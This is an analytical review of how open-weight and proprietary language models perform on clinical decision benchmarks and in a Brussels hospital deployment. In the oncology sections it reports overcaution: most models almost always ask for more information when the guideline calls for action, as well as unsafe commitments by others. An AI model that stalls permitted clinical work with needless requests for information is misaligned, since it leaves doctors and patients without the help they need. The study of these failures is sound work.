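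DeepSeek benefited mostly by refusing correctly more often. Of the requests it should have refused, it refused 68.6% when given ordinary text, 93.0% with the whole program and 100% with guidance. In medicine, the equivalent would be declining to recommend a treatment whose conditions the patient doesn't meet. The pattern was similar in the benchmark's healthcare section. Compared with the whole program, guidance fixed 16 tasks and broke 6 for DeepSeek, but fixed 14 and broke 54 for Qwen2.5-7B.

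When asked, both weak models could identify their current step in the program almost perfectly, but they failed to keep track of it on their own. GPT-4o mini often went on checking conditions after it had already completed the request. Showing Qwen2.5-7B the whole program alongside the current step didn't help, so missing context was not the cause.

This may explain why some procedures work well with small models and others work badly. In MedDEx, the model fills in the facts and ordinary code applies the guideline, which leaves the model with less to do. In Yu's guided version, the model has the extra job of operating the program while it talks to the customer. The results of *Harness-Zero* (2026) fit this explanation. Qwen3.6-35B scored 12 points lower when a second copy of itself reviewed and edited its steps than when ordinary code controlled them. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored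 1 point higher with the review than with the code.

### Strong models still benefit

If strong models could work out good procedures for themselves, open-weight models with procedures would gradually catch up with the strong models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, by comparing a general harness with one designed for these games. The specialised harness organised the model's observations, required a written description of how the game worked and restarted lost games automatically, but revealed no additional rules.

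With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, the score rose from 90.96 to 97.85 out of 100, at 46% higher token cost. The weaker GPT-5.5, at a lower setting, rose from 34.86 to 53.19. GPT-5.5 gained more points but closed only 28% of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 76% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing points gained can therefore understate how useful a procedure is to a strong model. In a hospital, cutting errors from nine to two per hundred patients would matter a great deal.

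Rodionov let a script restart lost games instead of leaving this to the model, which already had the rule. This very small change alone recovered between about a third and three-fifths of the difference between the two harnesses.

Frontier models can also improve on long clinical tasks with better agent software. In *Asclepius*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 manage simulated emergency department shifts with 12 patients each. They started from a harness with a handwritten manual, then added a library of treatment guidance and separate model calls for triage, diagnosis and treatment. A second copy of Claude also revised the manual after practice shifts.

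The average score for diagnosis barely changed (4.39 and 4.38 out of 5), but the score for carrying out critical actions rose from 2.94 to 3.67. The gain was slightly smaller on four shifts that the revising copy had never seen. The clearest improvement was in errors of omission. With the original harness, 19% of the patients whom Claude had diagnosed correctly got no treatment specific to their disease, compared with 9% with the full system. Language models did the grading, each shift ran only once, and the researchers didn't test any open-weight models.

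## Choosing between cancer guideline pathways

A program can reliably carry out a guideline's rules, but someone first has to choose the right part of the guideline and notice when a necessary fact is missing. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* tests whether language models can do this. The cases in its Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark describe cancer patients at a point where a decision is due, and the model has to give the next step. The researchers ran nine models on it in May 2026, with a fixed answer format but no tools or planner.

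### Two tracks and a worked item

The benchmark has 2,005 items in two tracks. The guideline track has 1,586 items, which a language model and ordinary code produced from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a widely used US source. The case track has 419 items from published reports on colorectal cancer, mostly cancer that had spread or returned. In the case track, the model being tested has to recommend specific drugs, and the correct answer is the treatment the patient received.

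| Type of item | Number | What the model has to do | Solved by no model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel options | 920 | Separate two or more treatments that the guideline allows | 21.7 |
| Missing information | 348 | Ask for the fact on which the decision depends | 47.4 |
| Unresolved evidence | 69 | Name the evidence that would show which pathway applies | 34.8 |
| Handoff | 136 | Move the patient to another section of the same guideline | 77.2 |
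| Pathway choice | 110 | Choose the right pathway before reasoning within it | 64.5 |
| Single path | 3 | Take the only step that the guideline supports | 66.7 |
| Colorectal cases | 419 | Recommend drugs for a real patient | 66.3 |

One missing-information item describes a patient with metastatic colorectal cancer whose record doesn't give the tumour's RAS and BRAF status. Antibodies that block the EGFR protein generally don't work if the tumour has a RAS mutation, so the correct answer is to stop and request genetic testing. A model that recommends one of these antibodies straight away has made an unsafe commitment, even if the test would have supported its choice.

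The model has to choose a pathway before it can consider a particular operation or drug. For a patient with liver cancer and cirrhosis, it first has to use the stage to decide between surgery, a transplant and drug treatment. In a typical handoff between pathways, a breast cancer patient develops brain metastases, and the model has to move from the section on drug treatment to the one on the brain.

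### Scoring by ordinary code

The scorer uses no language model, so the same answer always gets the same verdict and no model grades its own work. It first checks whether the model made the right kind of decision, such as stopping for information or going ahead with treatment. It then checks the content. When the right decision is to stop, the code compares the facts that the model requested with a reference list:

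F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of requested facts that are on the reference list, and recall is the share of the list that the model requested. If the list contains RAS and BRAF and the model requests RAS and HER2, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The real calculation also gives less weight to common words such as "status".

When the right decision is to act, the code accepts the model's next step if its wording overlaps with the guideline's by at least 0.35. For the colorectal cases, it compares lists of drugs. A correct answer must have an F1 of at least 0.67, the same treatment aim as the reference, and no drug that the reference rules out. A model that names two of the doctor's three drugs and no others scores 0.8, which is above the threshold. Under strict matching, a model that names capecitabine instead of the closely related fluorouracil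 gets no credit for that drug.

### Results for nine models

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first two score columns cover each track as a whole, and the last three cover types of guideline item.

| Model | Type | Guideline track | Case track | Parallel options | Handoff | Pathway choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | proprietary | 37.2 | 28.0 | 49.7 | 13.2 | 17.3 |
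| GLM-5.1 | open-weight | 32.5 | 33.8 | 47.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-5 | open-weight | 32.2 | 20.7 | 45.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | proprietary | 31.8 | 27.3 | 45.9 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | open-weight | 31.5 | 23.4 | 43.6 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 30.2 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 27.7 | 20.6 | 40.7 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 23.0 | 19.8 | 32.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
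| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | proprietary | 15.8 | 19.7 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 10.0 |

The paper counts five open-weight models, including Qwen3.6-Plus, and four proprietary models. But Qwen3.6-Plus is proprietary, according to The Decoder's headline *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days*, so only four of the models are open-weight. A hospital may also need permission to use MiniMax M2.7, because its license requires written authorisation for commercial use.

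Claude scored 4.7 points higher than GLM-5.1 on the guideline track, a statistically significant difference. The next five models, from GLM-5.1 to GPT-5.5, scored too close together to rank. On the case track, GLM-5.1 scored highest, although its confidence interval overlaps with Claude's.

All nine models failed on 845 of the 2,005 items (42.1%). Combining the models could raise the share solved from 34.2% with Claude alone to at most 57.9%, and a hospital would reach that limit only if it could always tell which model was right.

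Models fail most often on handoffs and pathway choice, which make up 16% of the guideline items but 31% of those that no model solved. All nine guideline items on which no model earned any credit were one of these two types. Still, if models became perfect at both, the unsolved share of the guideline track would fall only from 35.7% to 24.7%. In most of the remaining unsolved items, the right response was to ask for something, and the models didn't ask for the right things.

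The paper attributes the pathway failures to poor judgement about which line of reasoning applies, but caution probably explains some of them too. Handoffs and pathway choices require the model to act, and most of these models almost always asked for more information instead.

### Unsafe commitment and caution

The paper counts an unsafe commitment when a model acts although the guideline calls for more information, or picks a treatment before confirming that the patient is eligible. GPT-5.5 did this on 20.6% of the guideline items and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made 331 unsafe commitments, up from 104 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stopped for lack of evidence 4 times, down from 155.

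The guideline called for action on about 16% of the items. GPT-5.5 chose to act on 27.0% and Gemini 3.1 on 33.0%, while the seven cautious models did so on 5.2% to 9.0%.

The cautious models also don't seem much better at choosing when to act. If they acted on at most 9.0% of items and committed unsafely on at least 4.2%, then about half or more of their actions were unsafe, compared with 76% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for Gemini 3.1. These ratios are rough because the paper adds up two failure labels that might sometimes apply to the same answer. But they suggest that the cautious models are safer mainly because they rarely act.

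Depending on the model, the reasoning included the correct next step but the answer did not on 3.1% to 9.1% of items. The rate was highest for Qwen3.6-Plus (9.1%), GLM-5 (8.4%) and MiniMax M2.7 (8.3%). For a patient whose record is complete, this error could lead to an unnecessary test or a delay in treatment.

### What a hospital would be trading

The open-weight model GLM-5.1 scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on this benchmark's guideline track and made at least 13 fewer unsafe commitments per 100 decisions. A hospital choosing it over GPT-5.5 would therefore not give up accuracy for safety on this benchmark, but it might if the alternative were a different model.

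With GLM-5.1, the hospital would get about five fewer correct answers per 100 than with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The benefit is less clear because both are among the seven cautious models, and the paper gives a single range for all seven. Their rates of unsafe commitment therefore differ by at most 3.5 points, and either model's could be higher. There is clearer evidence against Claude in the case track, where it recommended a contraindicated drug in 6.0% of cases, the highest rate of the nine models.

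I would put more weight on a different number.

Even Claude got fewer than four in ten guideline items right, so a doctor would have to check every answer from any of these models. This gives a cautious model an advantage, because a doctor can dismiss an unnecessary question faster than a confident but wrong treatment plan. The advantage shrinks if nearly every answer is a request for more information, since busy doctors may stop reading the answers.

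### Weak points in the benchmark

The mix of items favours cautious models. A model that always asked for more information would make the right kind of decision on 1,337 of the 1,586 guideline items (84%). In a clinic where most records are complete, the cautious models would look worse and GPT-5.5 might look better.

Experts also disagree about when essential information is missing. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two oncologists independently judged treatment recommendations for 50 invented lung cancer patients, many of them chosen because AI systems had disagreed about them. The oncologists gave the same verdict on 34. Of the ten cases labeled in the reference set as lacking essential information, one oncologist agreed on all ten and the other on only one, usually because the latter accepted the genetic evidence without knowing the patient's general fitness or earlier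 treatment. Some of the "unsafe" commitments in the larger benchmark might likewise be ones that a competent oncologist would make.

A word-overlap threshold can reject a correct answer and accept a wrong one. Suppose the guideline's next step is "refer for liver transplant evaluation". The answer "assess the patient for transplantation" means nearly the same but shares only the word "for". The answer "refer for liver resection evaluation" shares four of the five words but concerns a different operation.

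Two oncologists checked a sample of the scorer's verdicts and agreed with 228 of 245 (93.1%). They agreed with all nine "incorrect" verdicts in the sample, but with so few, the error rate for such verdicts could still be as high as about 30%. The paper also relies on these nine to defend the 42.1% figure, although most of the unsolved items got "partial" verdicts from all nine models. One of the oncologists disagreed with 9% of the partial verdicts. Those partial answers averaged only 0.09 out of 1 on content, so a more lenient scorer would probably count only some of them as correct.

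The case track is the weakest part of the evidence. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and the benchmark accepts only what one physician or team did for that patient, so a model that recommends the standard treatment can fail. The researchers had two other oncologists check the reference answers for 80 unsolved items, and both considered only two of them wrong. But only three of the 80 came from the case track, which supplies a third of the unsolved items. The guideline track's 35.7% is therefore a better estimate of what these models couldn't do than the overall 42.1%.

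### Whether open-weight models are generally cautious

All nine models date from April 2026 or earlier. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, some of them newer, on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. Each model received only the evidence available at the time of the decision. A language model graded the answers against criteria written for each patient. The grader agreed with clinicians on 80.1% of ratings, while clinicians agreed with each other on 84.0%.

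The table shows how often a model broke at least one safety requirement in 177 treatment decisions.

| Model | Type | Decisions with a safety violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | proprietary | 14.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | open-weight | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | proprietary | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | proprietary | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | open-weight | 26.6 |
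| Gemini 3.1 | proprietary | 30.5 |

Gemini 3.1 did badly on safety in both studies, but whether a model's weights are public doesn't determine how safe it is. An open-weight Qwen model was nearly the safest of these models when it reasoned before answering, and among the least safe when it didn't. With reasoning on, it also ranked third of the 30 models on decision quality, behind GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Luna, a strong result for a model with 27 billion parameters.

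Zhang and colleagues also varied the request while keeping the patient and the grading the same. A brief, open request lowered decision quality in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. A detailed checklist raised it in 28 of them, by a median of only 2.2 points. But the checklist also led 28 models to make more statements that the record didn't support, and 19 models scored lower on safety. A checklist can push a model to fill in items for which it has no evidence. In one case, the answer advised interrupting radiotherapy without establishing whether the patient was still receiving it.

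### When to depart from the guideline

Surgeons sometimes have good reason to depart from the correct guideline pathway, such as doing a smaller operation because the patient is frail or a larger one because the tumour has grown into a neighbouring organ. Yanagita, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Not Whether to Operate but How Far?*, tested whether seven open-weight models running on local computers could recognise such patients. They used the cases of 109 consecutive colorectal cancer patients from two hospitals. For each patient, a surgical conference had decided before the operation whether to follow the recommended procedure or modify it in one of four ways.

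The conferences modified the procedure for 44 patients (40.4%). The models matched the conference's decision for 64.2% to 76.1% of patients with an ordinary prompt. A program that always answered "follow the guideline" would have matched 59.6%, so the models did better than that by only 5 to 18 patients. Cohen's kappa corrects for such easy agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

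The models' agreement scores ranged from 0.243 to 0.501, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the 44 patients whose operation the conference had modified, the models named the right modification in only 6 to 14 cases.

Yanagita and colleagues also tried a structured prompt with three successive checks based on how surgeons reason. The prompt raised kappa for the three weakest models and lowered it for the two strongest. Chance could produce much of this pattern, because models that happen to score unusually high or low in a small sample tend to score closer to the middle when tested again. OpenAI's GPT-OSS changed its answer for 20 of the 109 patients when the researchers repeated the test with the same settings.

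That study included no proprietary models, so it doesn't show whether they are better at choosing between guideline pathways. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) compared the recommendations of Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 and open-weight MedGemma 27B with the decisions of a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a patient's treatment. Across 300 patients at one hospital, Gemini chose the same category of treatment as the board 85.0% of the time. MedGemma did so 70.3% or 73.5% of the time, depending on a setting that controls randomness. Senior members of the board rated 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations safe and about 62% of MedGemma's.

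The comparison is unequal because only Gemini had a treatment guideline in its prompt. The guideline was about 85,000 tokens, too long for the hospital's local setup. A hospital with similar hardware would face the same limit unless it gave the model only the relevant passages. The 11 to 15 point gap therefore reflects both the difference between the models and the benefit of the guideline. MedGemma did worst on surgery and other interventions, where it matched the board in only 11% or 22% of cases.

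All these studies treat the decision of one doctor or one group as correct, although another group might have decided differently. BEACON, a study listed by TrialX, avoids this by giving each of 100 invented cancer cases to two independent tumour boards and to five frontier models. It scores the answers against the boards' consensus and a fixed table of guideline recommendations. How often the two boards agree would also give a realistic ceiling for the models' scores.

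## Potential harm in advice to physicians

The cancer studies mainly measured accuracy, which gives equal weight to recommending a needless blood test and recommending a fatal drug. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) scored advice by how much it could harm the patient. Their benchmark, NOHARM, uses questions that generalist doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford Health Care in California. They released a revised version in July 2026.

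### How the score works

NOHARM has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and ten altered versions of each case. Physicians changed details to protect the patients, but the cases still lack much of the context that was missing from the real requests. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic, and a physician merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, then rated the actions from 1 to 9. Three members rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, which gave 12,747 ratings.

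| Rating | Judgement | Possible error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Should recommend | Omission | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Should recommend | Omission | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Should recommend | Omission | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Should not recommend | Commission | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Should not recommend | Commission | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Should not recommend | Commission | Severe | 24 |

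An error counts as severe only if all three raters judged it severe, and otherwise drops to moderate. The benchmark's rates of severe harm are therefore fairly conservative. For actions that should or should not be recommended, the three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

The model being tested writes a plan in its own words, and another language model matches the plan to the rated actions. The score is F1, the same combination of precision and recall as in the oncology benchmark, but with each action weighted by severity:

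precision = weight of the appropriate actions in the plan ÷ weight of all rated actions in the plan

recall = weight of the appropriate actions in the plan ÷ weight of all appropriate actions for the case

The paper's simplified example is a patient with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. The appropriate actions are a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, while an opioid painkiller or an advanced scan would be inappropriate. The following ratings are invented. If the panel rated the urine test and the antibiotic 8, the advice 7, the opioid 2 and the scan 3, the appropriate actions would have a total weight of 8 + 8 + 1 = 17.

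| Plan | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine test, antibiotic, scan | 16/17 = 0.94 | 16/17 = 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Urine test, advice | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/17 = 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Urine test, antibiotic, advice, opioid | 17/25 = 0.68 | 17/17 = 1.00 | 0.81 |

The second plan includes no inappropriate actions but scores lowest because it leaves the infection untreated. With equal weights, it would have scored higher than the first plan (0.80 versus 0.67), because both include two of the three appropriate actions but the first adds a needless scan.

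A severe error reduces the score for the whole case to zero. The sample case in ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the public repository for the benchmark, concerns a patient who reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. The sample answer is to refer the patient urgently to an allergist and withhold the next dose until the allergist approves it. If all three raters had given withholding the dose a 9, a plan that omitted this step would score zero, however good the rest was.

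The grader can count an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it, which inflates the number of omissions. But the list of actions came from eight language models, so it may lack actions that none of them generated, and a model can't lose marks for leaving those out.

### How often advice could cause severe harm

The main analysis covered 20 general language models and four clinical tools. Following the advice unchanged could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst, compared with 37% if the doctor did nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were errors of omission.

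Doing nothing can cause only errors of omission, so 37% of cases had at least one critical action to miss. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it missed a critical action in about 20% of all cases, or more than half of the cases that had one. The true figure is probably higher, because omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models.

In the oncology benchmark, models that kept asking for more information made few unsafe commitments. The same caution could count against them on NOHARM, where a plan that delays a critical test or drug is a severe error.

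The researchers chose cases with some clinical significance, in which a doctor had already been worried enough to ask a specialist, so the 37% is not the risk of taking no action for patients in general. All the cases were outpatient questions, so the rates may not apply to hospital wards.

### Where open-weight models stand

In the first version of the benchmark, the best open-weight models scored close to the proprietary ones. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) gives overall scores of 58.1% for the open-weight DeepSeek R1, 58.3% for GPT-5 and 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were among the eight models that had suggested actions for the list, so none had that advantage over the others. They are 2025 models, and DeepSeek R1 is far too large for most clinics to run.

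The evidence on smaller models, such as the MedGemma family, is less direct. Wu and colleagues tested 45 general and medical language models and compared the results with the models' scores on six general benchmarks. Across all the models, those with higher benchmark scores made fewer severe errors, which suggests that a model small enough to run on a clinic's own computer may make more of them. Among the top half of models, however, benchmark scores had almost no relation to the rate of severe errors. A hospital that can run a large open-weight model can therefore infer little about its safety from how many months the model lags behind the frontier.

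Wu and colleagues also tested whether a developer could cheat by training on the public cases. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model on those cases, and it then scored almost perfectly on them but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main tests showed that pattern, which is reassuring for open-weight models in particular, since their developers rarely disclose the training data.

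A hospital can also have its own system tested. ARISE accepts any system that can receive a case over the internet and return a written plan within 300 seconds, and estimates that a full run of a large model costs $125 to $400. A system on a closed network could not be tested this way, but the hospital could run the public cases internally on its open-weight model, first alone and then with a procedure.

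### Clinical tools against general models

The four clinical tools search medical sources and write their answers from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to AMBOSS, which sells one of them, the other three are OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. The four tools had the lowest rates of severe error on NOHARM. As a group, they also scored higher than the four strongest general models, which were the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best open-weight model.

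Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the four tools, so their order means little. Fortune (2026) reported that Doximity's tool ranked first, and AMBOSS also advertises a first-place ranking.

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 found that the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI did worse on three benchmarks than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026).

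The two studies share only one clinical tool, OpenEvidence, and they tested different skills. The *Nature Medicine* comparison used 500 medical exam questions from MedQA. The strongest general models score near the ceiling on these, so looking things up can add little. It also used HealthBench, whose criteria cover qualities such as communication as well as medical content. NOHARM counts only actions and their possible harm, and it penalizes answers much longer than the experts' own. A short, well-sourced list of orders would therefore do better under NOHARM's rules than under HealthBench's.

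Scores may also depend on the prompt and on how researchers access the products. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged complete answers, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, though the tools still led. The researchers reached the tools through direct software connections, but on a tenth of the cases they also typed the questions into the products by hand. Every product tested both ways scored lower by hand. The two tests took place on different dates, so product updates might explain some of the difference.

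A separate test of triage advice is more consistent with NOHARM. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report that the tool's mistakes tended towards caution. In an earlier benchmark, ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were.

It is unclear why the clinical tools did well on NOHARM, and the reason matters to a hospital with a closed network. The companies that make them might have better sources, better instructions or a stronger underlying model. An open-weight model that searches good medical references would share only some of these advantages.

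### The same case in other words

To make the altered versions, a language model proposed 20 changes to each case, such as an additional item in the medical history. Specialists then chose ten that made the case look different without changing the right advice. Every model performed worse on the altered versions, but the clinical tools declined less than the general models, and weaker models declined proportionally more than stronger ones.

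Wu and colleagues express much of this loss as a model's worst result across the versions of a case, and that result falls as versions are added even if the wording has no effect. If a model has a 90% chance of giving safe advice each time, whatever the wording, the chance of at least one unsafe answer across the original and ten altered versions is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%. Part of the loss may therefore be ordinary run-to-run variation, though an unsafe answer is equally dangerous to the patient whether it comes from that variation or from the wording.

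Changes to exam questions can have larger effects. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". The questions required the same reasoning, but accuracy fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third. Models could no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer, whereas in NOHARM they had to ignore irrelevant details.

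### Why a checklist might help

A model that checks its own plan usually reviews only the actions the plan contains, so it can overlook missing ones. A checklist draws attention to these omissions. The actions in NOHARM fall into five groups (tests, drugs, counselling, follow-up and procedures), and ordinary code could reject a plan until the model had either recommended something in each group or stated that nothing was needed. This requirement is similar to the fixed output format in the radiology study, so even a small open-weight model should be able to meet it.

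The prompt for complete answers comes closest to testing this idea, and it helped the general models. However, a model could fill the headings with unnecessary or harmful actions, much as the detailed checklist in the nasopharyngeal cancer study led models to make unsupported statements.

Because omissions are so common, a checklist that reduces them could add some errors of commission without raising the overall rate of severe errors. For example, a hypothetical model might make a severe error in 20% of cases, 16% by omission and 4% by commission. If a checklist halved the omissions to 8%, severe errors of commission could triple to 12% before the total returned to 20%.

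Gaps in the model's knowledge would limit a checklist, as they limited EviDx. The heading "drugs" helps the model decide about the next nivolumab dose only if the model knows that a severe reaction is a reason to withhold it.

### One model reviewing another

A second model could also check the first one's output for omissions. Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements. In self-review, a model revises its own plan. In a serial chain, a different model revises the plan. In a parallel ensemble, several models write plans independently and another combines them.

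The models in these teams came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the July 2026 results don't show what a team of open-weight models could do. GPT-5.5 did the final step in the three highest-scoring teams. The researchers compared each kind of team with its best single member, a stricter test than comparing it with the average member. The best teams had higher F1 scores than their best members, but that gain can't be converted directly into a number of severe errors avoided.

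Some teams of models did worse than their members did alone. Wu and colleagues warn against combining models without regard to their order or relative strength. The warning makes sense because the last model determines what stays in the plan, and a weak final model can delete a good recommendation.

A reviewer is also more useful if it misses different things from the model it reviews. In a hypothetical example, the first model leaves out a critical action in 10% of cases. A reviewer that catches 60% of these omissions lowers the rate to 4%, but a copy of the first model, which would miss most of the same things, might catch only 20% and lower the rate to 8%.

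The study's first version used one writer and up to two reviewers in series, and each reviewer saw everything the earlier models had received and written. These teams included open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek. A hospital could build something similar from two unrelated open-weight models, although small models in the earlier experiments mostly did worse when copies of the same model discussed or reviewed the work.

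### Physicians with GPT-5.4

Developers usually answer concerns about errors by saying that a doctor reviews the advice. Wu and colleagues tested how doctors use AI advice in a randomised study of 101 US generalist physicians from academic and community practices. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any tools they chose. The order varied between physicians, and each served as their own comparison.

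Physicians scored modestly higher when they were allowed to use AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. Some physicians who were allowed to use it never opened the chat. The difference in scores between physicians who used AI and those who didn't was larger than the gain from being allowed to use it, but physicians chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Those who used the chat usually sent one message, and sending more wasn't associated with better plans.

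The physicians often left useful suggestions from GPT-5.4 out of their plans, but they also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding the omitted suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced better results than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved alone. This estimate is an upper limit, because physicians in a real clinic aren't told which suggestions are good.

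### Will the doctor catch a weaker model's errors?

An omission is harder for a doctor to catch than a wrong drug in a plan, because the doctor has to think of the missing action unaided. Generalists had sent these cases to specialists for help, so the person reviewing the advice often didn't know the answer.

Even a doctor who catches many omissions doesn't make up for the difference between models. Suppose one model misses a critical action in 5% of cases and a weaker one in 20%, and the doctor would think of the missing action half the time. The doctor would still miss the action in 2.5% of cases with the stronger model and 10% with the weaker one, which is four times as many. If the model and the doctor tend to miss the same difficult cases, the doctor helps less with both models.

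The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Wu and colleagues argue that greater accuracy can make this worse, because doctors stop looking for errors they rarely see. A visibly weaker open-weight model might keep doctors more alert, but they would probably also trust it less and ignore more of its good suggestions, since the physicians in the study already ignored good suggestions from one of the strongest models available.

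The study had no group with an open-weight model, so it doesn't directly measure the potential harm of such models' advice. In the stroke study, advice from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 helped doctors, but they were choosing from a fixed list, which leaves much less room to forget something than an open-ended plan does.

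## Hospitals that run open-weight models

Most of the evidence so far comes from written cases, but some hospitals let their staff use open-weight models on real patients. Their published accounts mostly describe how people use the systems, with much less about whether the advice is good.

### An assistant inside the patient record

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B into Epic, its patient record software. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the system. A doctor types a question into a chat window inside a patient's record, and ordinary software gathers the material the model will read.

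The software always supplies the date, the user's role and the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and vaccinations. Each clinical entry includes the date it was recorded, so the model can treat old information as possibly outdated. The software then adds at most 20 of the hospital's own notes and reports, to a limit of 50,000 characters. It can also fetch the ten most recent letters and scan reports from other care providers in Brussels.

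For questions about the medical literature, the model writes a query to search a local copy of selected PubMed articles and picks three documents from the results. Every answer comes with a list of its sources, which the doctor can open in the record. Constrained decoding enforces a format when other software has to read the output. The procedure has no planner or rule executor, so it controls what the model reads and leaves the reasoning to the model.

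The 50,000-character limit allows roughly 8,000 words, or between three and eight discharge letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words each. For a patient with a long history, the limit may exclude an old but important report.

The model runs on a $400,000 server with eight GPUs, which can handle about two requests per second. In five months of hospital-wide use, staff sent 20,225 messages, or about 127 a day. The server could process 127 requests in about a minute, although one message can trigger several. The hospital also uses the server for clinical coding, model training and research. If the server lasts five years at this rate of use and its full price is assigned to the assistant, the hardware would cost about $2.30 per conversation. Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models could do many of the same tasks on hardware costing under $50,000, which would lower the figure to about $0.30.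 Neither figure includes staff or electricity.

### What the staff used it for

The pilot lasted a month and involved 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen used the assistant daily, and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it between 8 May and 13 October 2025. The table gives the percentage of conversations for each purpose.

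| Purpose | Pilot (482 conversations) | Hospital-wide (14,910 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29.2 | 36.8 |
| Summarising | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Writing notes | 15.1 | 20.7 |
| Diagnosis or decision support | 25.1 | 11.0 |
| Other | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Griot and colleagues conclude that clinicians mainly use such assistants to find and combine information, and don't hand diagnostic reasoning over to them. The figures support this, but they probably undercount decisions. Qwen itself classified the conversations, and in the pilot it received only the first message and an automatically generated title. A conversation that began with a request for old test results and ended with a question about treatment would have been classified as finding information. Even 11% amounts to 1,643 conversations, or about ten a day.

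Finding a fact can also be hard to separate from making a decision. Geriatricians asked the assistant for the facts behind HEMORR2HAGES, a score that estimates the risk of bleeding on blood thinners. It found the raw data but misread parts of the score, such as the bleeding item, which should reflect active bleeding. One physician agreed with the assistant's conclusion that the patient needed a blood thinner and close monitoring, but corrected several items in its calculation. A rule executor could add up such a score reliably once the model had extracted the facts, as in MedDEx.

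The assistant sometimes contributed an idea. When a physician asked what could explain a patient's low oxygen level, its suggestions included tuberculosis, which the team had not considered. The physician replied that they would rule it out. The account doesn't include the final diagnosis.

The study did not measure patient outcomes, time saved or the accuracy of the answers, and it included no proprietary model for comparison. Use was fairly light, averaging 14.5 conversations per user over the five months.

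### Monitoring and updating

Users could rate each answer and give a reason. In the pilot they rated 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively, and the most common reason for a negative rating was an omission. After the hospital-wide launch, the system had over a thousand users but received 190 ratings, little more than one a day. These covered less than 1% of the answers, and 100 of them were negative.

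Ratings can't measure how often the assistant is wrong, because people can only report errors they notice. Some of the reported omissions were not caused by the model. In one case, the assistant left out pathology results because the hospital's data connection had not indexed them correctly, so a frontier model would have missed them too.

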